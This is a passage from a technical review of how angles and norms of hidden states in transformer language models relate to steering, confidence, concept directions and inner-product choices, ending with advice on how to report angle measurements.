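At the strongest steering, raising the norm by 20 percent reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Across all norm factors from 0.9 to 1.2, task scores at a given $\gamma$ differed by at most 2.5 points. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the norm controls stability.

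Even with the factor of 1.8, a perplexity 84 times the normal value means that the model predicts ordinary text very badly. At $\gamma$ = 0.3, steering achieves most of the available task improvement with far less damage, and the norm factor makes almost no difference. The difference of 2.5 points is also not small compared with the effect of steering itself, since the task improvement at $\gamma$ = 0.7 grew from 2.3 points with a norm factor of 0.9 to 4.8 with a factor of 1.2.

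Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a short hidden state has too little capacity for both the concept and the rest of the context. But in a pre-norm model, the next sublayer receives the same normalized vector for every $\beta$. If that sublayer adds an update $\Delta$, the result is

$$\beta h + \Delta = \beta\left(h + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right).$$

The same reasoning applies to all later layers, and the final normalization removes the common factor $\beta$. If we ignore the tiny constant $\epsilon$ in the normalization, raising the norm at every position by 20 percent therefore has the same effect on the output as making all later updates one sixth smaller.

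This suggests a different explanation for the lower perplexity. After a strong rotation, the later layers receive inputs unlike any from training and may produce harmful updates. Reducing the effect of these updates would then limit the damage. Either way, the experiment refutes the claim that norm is irrelevant, because the norm determines how much the later layers can change a hidden state.

Other comparisons in the study show that keeping the norm fixed does not guarantee stability:

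- Addition with a separate strength for each token reached the same angles as rotation at fixed norm, but lengthened the states. At high $\gamma$, it caused much less damage to perplexity and to accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge.
- Addition with one strength for all tokens worked about equally well whether or not Aparin and Gaintseva restored the original norm afterward.
- Rotating every token by the same angle kept the norm fixed, but at high $\gamma$ it raised perplexity far more than adding one vector and restoring the norm.

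It is unclear why the norm matters so much in the first comparison and so little in the second. Attention sinks may explain the third, because their hidden states have enormous norms. Adding a vector of ordinary size barely turns such a state, while a fixed rotation turns it as far as any other state. Repeating the experiment without steering the first token would test this.

The direction of $w$ also matters beyond its cosine with $u$. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned $w$ by 0.2 radians (11 degrees) while keeping its norm and its cosine with $u$ fixed, perplexity rose by 22 to 23 percent.

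The steering experiments used only one layer per model, one random seed and two splits of the data. The concepts were truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, and their directions were all calculated in the same way. At $\gamma$ = 0.7, the largest norm factor tested, 1.2, gave the lowest perplexity in every comparison, so the best value may be higher.

### Does fixed-norm rotation steer better?

The method that You and colleagues propose moves a hidden state a fraction $t$ of the way along the arc toward a "truthful" direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two, the new state is

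$$h' = r\left(\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\frac{h}{r} + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,u\right).$$

For the perpendicular state in the earlier example, $t$ = 0.41 gives the same result as rotation to $\gamma$ = 0.6.

A gate chooses $t$ separately for each token. It calculates $\delta = -\tanh(\kappa\cos\theta)$, which is positive when the state points away from the truthful direction. If $\delta$ is below a threshold, the method leaves the state unchanged, and above the threshold $t$ increases with $\delta$. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply $\delta$ changes near perpendicular. With $\kappa = 20$, the value in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a state only 2.9 degrees past perpendicular has a $\delta$ of 0.76.

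The table compares the TruthfulQA scores of this method with those from adding one fixed vector. The first score averages three multiple-choice measures. For freely written answers, two trained judge models estimate the share that are truthful and the share that are informative.

| Model | Method | Multiple choice | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 38.2% | 82.3% | 58.6% |
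| | Addition | 40.5% | 84.6% | 58.7% |
| | Gated rotation | 53.2% | 82.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 39.2% | 83.7% | 88.9% |
| | Addition | 43.2% | 99.0% | 68.6% |
| | Gated rotation | 51.6% | 88.0% | 88.4% |

The large multiple-choice gains support the claim that changing the direction changes the output. You et al. credit the fixed norm for much of the improvement, but their gated rotation also turns each token by a different angle than addition does and leaves some tokens unchanged. When they compared the two methods without the gate, and both reduced the variety of hidden states by the same amount, rotation was 8 to 10 points more accurate on multiple choice. However, the angles still differed from token to token. Aparin and Gaintseva isolate the norm's effect better by restoring the norm after addition, and they find little benefit.

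Too much rotation can also make answers less informative. You et al. raised the maximum steering strength step by step at layer 24 of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no instruction training. At full strength, 96.9 percent of answers were truthful, up from 37.9 percent without steering, but only 11.7 percent were informative, down from 95.8 percent. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed high, so that measure alone would not have revealed the problem.

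### Changing only angle or only norm in calendar tasks

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) studied where in a model the direction and norm of hidden states affect the answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B prompts that ask, for example, which month is four months from January. They used 144 prompts about months, 49 about days of the week and 144 about hours on a clock. Llama, Mistral and Qwen answered 95, 85 and 70 percent of the month prompts correctly when Haim and McNamee compared only the logits of the twelve months.

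They changed hidden states at one layer at a time, either at an input token, such as the starting month, or at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the answer. For the input token, they calculated the average state for each month. For the last token, they averaged the states of all prompts that led to the same answer. They then moved a state toward another month's average in three ways:

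| Change | At the input tokens | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Add the difference between the two averages | Effective in roughly the first two thirds of layers | Effective in roughly the last third |
| Replace the direction, keep the norm | Little effect at any layer | Effective in roughly the last third |
| Replace the norm, keep the direction | Little effect at any layer | Little effect at any layer |

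The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Changing the direction of the last token's state in the late layers is therefore enough to change the answer, which strongly supports the second claim.

Replacing the direction at the input tokens had no effect, which is harder to explain. Replacing the norm there had no effect either, so the result does not show that early layers store the month in the norm. The result also seems to conflict with the weekday and month experiments by Engels and colleagues, in which replacing an input token's entire state in an early layer did change the answer. If two months' states have similar norms, replacing the direction is almost the same as replacing the entire state. Perhaps the average direction leaves out something the model needs. Replacing the direction and norm together would show whether the problem is the replacement itself.

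The null result for the norm is only weak evidence that the norm doesn't matter. Haim and McNamee set each norm to the average for the target answer. All prompts in a task end with the same word in nearly the same sentence, so these averages probably differ very little, and the experiment hardly changes the norm enough to show its effect. Their measure also covers only the preference between two particular answers, so it could miss other effects on the prediction.

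*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) avoids the first problem by making changes to direction and norm equally large. For a state of norm 10, a change of length 1 can either increase the norm to 11 or turn the state by about 5.7 degrees. The study applies such changes in layers 8 to 15 and measures next-token prediction and subject-verb agreement. It reports a double dissociation, in which each kind of change disproportionately damages one of the two abilities. This is evidence against treating the norm as irrelevant, although the study used only five random seeds.

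### Angles track differences between predictions

Haim and McNamee also looked for a link between geometry and prediction in ordinary text. They recorded the hidden state of the fourth-to-last token in each of a thousand short and a thousand long Wikipedia passages. For every pair of passages, they compared the distance between the two hidden states with the difference between the model's predicted probabilities at those tokens.

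In early layers, the angular distance between states did not correlate with the difference in their predictions. In late layers, the correlation was clearly positive, so states separated by smaller angles tended to give more similar predictions. Euclidean distance showed no such correlation. The correlation for angular distance disappeared when the words of each passage were shuffled.

Euclidean distance may have done worse because the tokens differed in norm, which angles ignore. As a check, Haim and McNamee compared the periods at the ends of the passages. With the same token in every passage, both Euclidean and angular distance correlated more strongly with prediction differences as depth increased.

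At the last layer, we should expect angles to do better than Euclidean distances because the final normalization removes the norm. The relation also appears well before that, around the depth where changing the last token's direction starts to affect the answer, and this finding is more informative.

### Is the norm an inverse temperature?

Haim and McNamee suggest that the norm of the final state acts as an *inverse temperature*, a factor that multiplies all logits before the softmax and so controls how confident the prediction is.

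Their formula applies the unembedding directly to the final hidden state. But all three of their models first apply RMSNorm, which discards the length of its input, so the norm of the final state can't act as an inverse temperature.

The suggestion holds for the vector that comes out of the normalization, because its length scales all the logits. But without the gain, that length is the same for every token, and the gain makes it vary only a little, and only because the direction varies. The suggestion would also apply to a model with no final normalization. At earlier layers, a longer state reduces the effect of later updates, which can make the prediction more or less confident depending on what those updates would have added.

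### Neurons that lower confidence by adding norm

Language models use the norm to regulate confidence, but in the opposite way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies *entropy neurons* in the last MLP. Each neuron in an MLP adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state. The vectors of entropy neurons are long, but they lie almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions.

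Some neurons have little direct effect on the logits but make the hidden state longer. The final normalization then shrinks the whole state to a fixed length, including the part that determines the logits. Suppose that part is initially the whole state, with length 10, and gives two tokens logits of 2 and 1, or probabilities of 73 and 27 percent. If a neuron adds a perpendicular component of length 10 that has no effect on the logits, the norm rises by 41 percent to 14.1. After normalization, the logits shrink to 1.41 and 0.71 and the probabilities become 67 and 33 percent, so the prediction is less confident even though the norm is larger.

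To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in prediction error over 25,600 tokens. They repeated the test while holding the final LayerNorm's scaling factor fixed. Fixing the factor removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models.

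One such neuron appears to keep GPT-2 small from making confident mistakes. When a text repeats itself, the model assigns a very high probability to the next token. When Stolfo and colleagues limited the neuron's activation during the repetition to its average from the first copy, the model became far more confident, and the entropy of its prediction fell by up to 70 percent.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) independently tests this on versions of GPT-2 that work without LayerNorm. Removing the three strongest neurons of this kind changed the entropy considerably in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, which is strong evidence that these neurons work through normalization.

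The mechanism also makes norm and direction hard to separate. Adding a perpendicular component lengthens the state and turns it toward directions that have little or no effect on the logits. The model uses this added length to adjust confidence, but normalization removes it, so only the change in direction reaches the unembedding.

### Position, frequency and total strength

Researchers can also learn something about a token from its norm, whether or not the model uses it, most clearly at the start of a text. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms have a spread of 7 percent of their mean at the last prompt token but 479 percent across all prompt tokens, largely because of attention sinks. Norms vary less after the first few positions, so they make the first token easy to identify but are much less useful for telling later positions apart.

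The evidence on word frequency is less direct. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites earlier studies that link a word's frequency to the norm of its hidden states in BERT, including one that found smaller norms for more frequent words. But BERT is a post-norm model, so its normalization gives every state the same norm before applying the gain and bias. Any differences in norm after that depend only on the state's direction before the gain and bias, so they add no separate information.

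*Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) compares states with a reference state whose prediction is close to typical. In RoBERTa and Llama 2, the squared distance between a state and the reference grows approximately linearly with the difference between their predictions. Although the title refers to norm, the test for these models measures distance from the reference state rather than from the origin. That distance depends on both angle and norm, or on angle alone if all states have the same norm.

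For newer models, *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) proposes the norm as a signal of how reasoning develops. Suppose a hidden state is a sum of nearly perpendicular feature vectors of length 1 with strengths $z_1, z_2, \dots$ Then, by Pythagoras,

$$\|h\|^2 \approx z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots$$

The norm depends on the combined strength of the features, not on which ones are present. Two orthogonal features with strengths 3 and 4 give a norm of 5, and so does a single feature with strength 5. One massive activation can also contribute more to the norm than all the other features together.

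None of these findings contradicts the probe results, which cover truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. A norm that is almost the same for true and false answers can still differ greatly between the first token and the rest. To find out whether the norm adds information about word frequency or confidence, a researcher could train one probe on direction alone and another on both direction and norm. This comparison would show that the norm contains information the direction lacks only if the second probe did better on new texts.

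## Which angles are meaningful: the choice of axes and inner product

Every angle depends on an *inner product*, a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The dot product is the most familiar one. The general form is $a^\top M b$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length $a^\top M a$. The cosine then becomes

$$\cos_M(a,b) = \frac{a^\top M b}{\sqrt{a^\top M a}\,\sqrt{b^\top M b}} .$$

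If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. We can write any other $M$ as $A^\top A$, and the angle between $a$ and $b$ is then the ordinary angle between $Aa$ and $Ab$. Choosing an inner product therefore amounts to choosing axes, which the Polar Probe does by learning a matrix.

Many of the dot products in a transformer combine two different kinds of vector, such as a hidden state and a token's row in the unembedding. We can change both kinds in ways that cancel out, so that the output stays the same while the angles within each kind change. The transformer's use of dot products therefore doesn't determine which inner product we should use to measure those angles.

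### The output does not determine the angles

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show this for the last step of a language model. Let $x$ be the final hidden state after normalization. Multiply every token row $w_t$ by an invertible matrix $A$, and every $x$ by the inverse of its transpose. Then

$$(A w_t)\cdot(A^{-\top}x) = w_t\cdot x ,$$

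so every logit and every probability stays the same. In the example below, $A$ leaves (1, 0) unchanged and turns (0, 1) into (1, 1).

| | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of tokens 1 and 2 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| States $x$ and $y$ | (2, 1) and (−1, 2) | (2, −1) and (−1, 3) |
| Logits from $x$ | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Logits from $y$ | −1 and 2 | −1 and 2 |
| Angle between the rows | 90° | 45° |
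| Angle between the states | 90° | 135° |

These two versions produce the same output, so Park and colleagues see no obvious reason why angles based on the ordinary dot product should reflect meaning.

Parallelism, however, does not depend on $A$. If the difference between the rows for "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between those for "woman" and "man", the two differences remain parallel under every $A$. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem stating that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

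The problem also affects comparisons between probes and steering vectors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers store both as lists of $d$ numbers, although the two respond differently to a change of axes. A steering vector changes like a state, and a probe's weights change like a token row. In the example, a steering vector and a probe that both equal (1, 1) become (1, 0) and (2, 1). Their dot product is still 2, but the angle between them grows from 0 to 26.6 degrees.

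### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product based on what directions mean. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female. A *causal inner product* makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

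To find one, they assume that a randomly chosen vocabulary word's value on one concept reveals little about its value on a separable concept. Learning that a word is French, for example, hardly tells us whether it refers to a man or a woman. Now suppose that adding a vector $u$ to the final state changes one concept, and adding $v$ changes the other. The logit of token $t$ changes by $w_t\cdot u$ in one case and by $w_t\cdot v$ in the other. Under the assumption, these changes are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so $u^\top \text{Cov}(w)\,v = 0$, where $\text{Cov}(w)$ is the covariance matrix of the token rows. For differences $a$ and $b$ between token rows, the corresponding inner product is

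$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top\, \text{Cov}(w)^{-1}\, b .$$

This is the same as taking the dot product after *whitening* the token rows, which means changing the axes so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. It solves the original problem because multiplying all rows by $A$ also changes the covariance matrix, and the two effects cancel.

Other inner products besides the one given by the formula also make separable concepts perpendicular. For $d$ = 4,096, a symmetric matrix has about 8.39 million free entries, and this requirement leaves 4,096 of them open. Park and colleagues set these by convention and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so. The choice affects the angles between concepts that are not separable. For example, if $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular and equally long, $e_1 + e_2$ is 45 degrees from $e_1$. Doubling the length of $e_2$ keeps it perpendicular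 to $e_1$ but increases the angle between $e_1$ and the sum to about 63 degrees.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested its formula for the causal inner product on Llama-2-7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, four language pairs and word frequency. It estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between the unembedding rows of paired words, such as "king" and "queen". For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the difference for an individual pair aligned much more closely with the direction estimated from the other pairs than the differences for random word pairs did. Most concept directions were nearly perpendicular to each other under the causal inner product, while related concepts formed groups with larger inner products.

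Another test added a vector for the male-to-female concept to the final state for "Long live the". At a moderate strength, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell to fifth. At the two highest strengths, "king" dropped out of the top five. The same vector did not change the preference between "king" and "King". This shows that the directions can steer the output, but it adds little evidence for the inner product. The vector is added just before the unembedding, so each change in a logit difference is the causal inner product of the concept direction with the difference between the rows of the unembedding matrix for two tokens.

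The main objection is that nearly perpendicular directions are easy to find. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it should not appear. Whitening tends to produce it, and even without whitening, unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. The larger cosines within groups are not decisive either, because the French-to-German and French-to-Spanish directions both subtract French words. If they subtract the same words, their cosine would be 0.5 even if the French, German and Spanish vectors were unrelated and equal in length.

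*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also notes that the method works only for two-valued concepts whose contrasting words are single tokens. In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues extended it to categories such as "animal", using more than 900 related concepts in Gemma and Llama 3 models. Golechha and colleagues raise the same objection to those results. The original paper also doesn't address hidden states in the middle layers. The causal inner product is a consistent way to compare token rows, but the evidence that it captures meaning better than other choices is weak.

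### Arbitrary cosines in recommender systems

The best-known warning about cosine similarity comes from work on models simpler than transformers. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies matrix factorization, a method for recommending films and other items. The method gives each user and each item a vector, and the dot product of the two vectors predicts whether the user will like the item.

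Suppose two items have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), and a user has the vector (1, 3). The predictions are 6 and 0, and the cosine between the items is 0.8. If we multiply the second entry of every item by 3 and divide the second entry of every user by 3, the items become (3, 3) and (3, −3), and the user becomes (1, 1). The predictions are still 6 and 0, but the cosine between the items is now 0.

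Whether training prevents this depends on the *regularization*, the penalty that keeps the numbers small. If the penalty applies only to the predictions, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. In one extreme case, Steck and colleagues choose a rescaling that makes all the item vectors perpendicular to one another, so each item is similar only to itself. If the penalty applies separately to the user vectors and the item vectors, the solution is unique up to a rotation, which doesn't change the cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity.

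They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items from five clusters. They used simulated data, in which the true clusters are known, because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity. Different rescalings of the same trained model gave very different pictures of which items were alike, though they compared the pictures only by eye.

Steck and colleagues expect, but do not show, that the problem will be as bad or worse in deep networks, because different layers may have different regularization. Part of the argument applies directly to transformers, where the final normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Tripling one gain and dividing the matching column of the unembedding by 3 leaves all logits unchanged, as in the example.

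Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from how people train the vectors, not from the cosine. If training keeps all item vectors at length 1, rescaling the coordinates is no longer allowed because it would generally change some of those lengths. His proof overlooks special cases such as the four points (±0.71, ±0.71), which can be rescaled to (±0.87, ±0.5). They still have length 1, but the angle between the two on the right shrinks from 90 to 60 degrees. No such rescaling exists when there are many items in varied directions.

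Bouhsine concedes that normalizing vectors after training doesn't help and that the warning applies to deep networks. But transformers are trained with RMSNorm already in place, so the question is how much freedom RMSNorm leaves.

### RMSNorm permits only rotations of the residual stream

Suppose we multiply every hidden state in a pre-norm model by an invertible matrix $A$ and try to undo this in the matrix that reads the normalized copy. Ignoring the gain, that sublayer then receives

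$$A^{-1}\,\text{RMSNorm}(Ah) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|Ah\|} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|} .$$

The two agree for every state only if $A$ preserves all lengths, so it must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. For example, doubling the first axis turns the state (3, 4) into (6, 4) and raises its norm from 5 to 7.2. RMSNorm then divides by the larger norm, so the sublayer's input is 31 percent too short after we undo the stretch. The state (0, 5) is unaffected. Because the error depends on the state, no fixed matrix can correct it for every state. Scaling the whole stream by a common factor is also possible, because RMSNorm divides the factor out. Rotations and common scale factors both preserve angles.

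Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm can be rotated in any way without changing the model's output, provided the weights are adjusted to match. Elhage and colleagues had noted this freedom for models without normalization. *SliceGPT* uses it for compression, by rotating the stream so that its axes match its principal components and then deleting the axes with the least variation. Llama-2-70B kept 96 percent of its performance on multiple-choice tests after a quarter of it was removed, with no further training. The freedom does not extend to every invertible matrix, so *DOTResize*, a compression method from 2025, splits a general invertible matrix into a rotation and a remainder, and passes only the rotation through RMSNorm.

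Park and colleagues' argument and the one based on RMSNorm are both correct, but they apply to different vectors. RMSNorm fixes the angles between states in the residual stream. It doesn't fix the angles between the unembedding's token rows, because the final gain is applied between the stream and the unembedding. A rotation of the stream combined with new gains can give the token rows any set of angles that Park and colleagues' matrix $A$ could. Multiplying each column of the unembedding by its gain removes this freedom, so the angles between the resulting rows are fixed.

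### Where the reply fails

The gains cause the same problem at every layer, because we can undo any change to them by adjusting the next matrix. This makes angles measured after the gain partly arbitrary, unlike angles in the residual stream or in the normalized copy before the gain. The proof for *SliceGPT* likewise requires folding all gains into the next matrices first.

LayerNorm makes angles ambiguous in another way, because its output doesn't change when a multiple of the all-ones vector is added to a state. The states (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) are perpendicular. If we add 10 to every entry, they become (11, 9, 10, 10) and (10, 10, 11, 9), which are only 5.7 degrees apart, yet LayerNorm gives the same outputs. Subtracting each state's own mean before measuring the angle removes this ambiguity. Ashkboos and colleagues build the subtraction into the weights, which turns LayerNorm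 into RMSNorm. The correction is small in most trained models, and even in GPT-2 XL it lowers the cosine of two states by only about 0.04.

We have much more freedom inside an attention head. The attention weights depend on dot products between queries and keys, so we can multiply all keys by an invertible matrix and compensate in the queries. The recommender example applies here, with queries as users and keys as items. Many models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. This limits which matrices we can use, but we can still scale each pair of coordinates separately.

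Yao and colleagues give the example of *KeyDiff*, a 2025 method that saves memory by deleting cached keys based on their cosine similarity to other keys. It could delete different tokens for two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function. The method can still work well, but the angles between keys can't explain what the attention head computes.

| Site | Does the model's computation fix the angles? |
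|---|---|
| Residual stream, pre-norm with RMSNorm | Yes |
| Residual stream, pre-norm with LayerNorm | Yes, after subtracting each state's own mean |
| Normalized copy after the gain | No |
| Queries or keys in an attention head | No |
| Token rows of the unembedding | Only after multiplying in the final gain |

Comparing states from two layers requires the same axes in both. An ordinary residual connection guarantees this, because it adds each update to the old state without rotating it. Ashkboos and colleagues found that the principal components of different blocks were not aligned, so they gave each block its own rotation and added a matrix to the residual connection to convert between them. These rotations leave angles between states at the same layer unchanged, but the measured angle between a state at one layer and the next can take almost any value.

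A fixed angle may still not be meaningful, because later layers may amplify a small difference in one direction and discard a large one in another. The invariance also applies only to different descriptions of one trained model. A second training run might produce a model that behaves similarly but has different angles. Yao and colleagues therefore ask researchers to show that a geometric result is stable across training runs before attributing it to anything more general than the model they measured.

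### Would hyperbolic space fit better?

Language contains many hierarchies, such as syntax trees and categories with subcategories. Hyperbolic space can represent trees with little distortion because its volume grows exponentially with distance from a center. If hidden states were arranged like a tree, hyperbolic distances might describe them better than angles on a sphere.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested ten Llama and Qwen models for tree-like distances. They took four token states from a prompt, divided them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, and added the distances within the two pairs. In a tree, the two largest of these sums are always equal. With $s_1 \le s_2 \le s_3$ for the sums, their score is

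$$\delta_{\text{rel}} = \frac{(s_3 - s_2)/2}{\text{largest distance between any two states}} ,$$

so zero means perfectly tree-like. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report scores of about 0.995 in the middle layers and 0.55 to 0.68 at the last layer, and conclude that states become more tree-like near the output.

These scores cannot come from the formula. The triangle inequality limits $\delta_{\text{rel}}$ to 0.5 for any distances, and the corners of a square score only 0.29. A first token with an enormous norm would also push the score toward 0 rather than 1, because it increases the largest distance without increasing the difference between the sums. Until the calculation is clear, even the direction of the reported change with depth is uncertain. The same problem affects their finding that a Qwen model trained on code has lower scores on programming prompts than the base model. They found a similar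 difference for code that the two models generated, and this second difference also appeared with cosine distances and centered states.

Even a correctly calculated low score would not be enough evidence of a hierarchy. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so their three sums are nearly equal and their score is close to zero. These points match the simplest tree, a star with every point attached to one center, but they contain no hierarchy. Yang and colleagues also don't fit the states to a hyperbolic space. A convincing test would fit the states to both a sphere and a hyperbolic space with the same number of dimensions, and compare how well each preserves the distances and predicts the model's behavior.

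### How to report an angle

Yao and colleagues recommend stating where a representation comes from, how the researcher processed it and which changes of axes would leave the conclusion intact. For an angle between hidden states, five pieces of information cover most of this:

1. Name the model, the layer and the exact site. "Layer 16" is not enough, because the residual stream, the normalized copy and the keys at that layer have different angles.
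2. State the inner product and the reason for choosing it. The ordinary dot product is a sound default for the residual stream of a pre-norm model with RMSNorm. With LayerNorm, subtract each state's own mean first. For queries and keys, report the dot products between them instead of angles among the keys.
3. Say whether you subtracted an average hidden state, and which texts it came from. Mean-centering gives the same angles after any rotation of the stream. Standardizing or ranking the coordinates does not, so those results depend on the model's particular axes.
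4. Give a baseline from the same site, such as the average angle between random tokens after the same processing. For a claim about a type of model, repeat the measurement on several training runs.
5. Explain how you treated the first token and any others with massive activations. If leaving them out changes the result, report both values.
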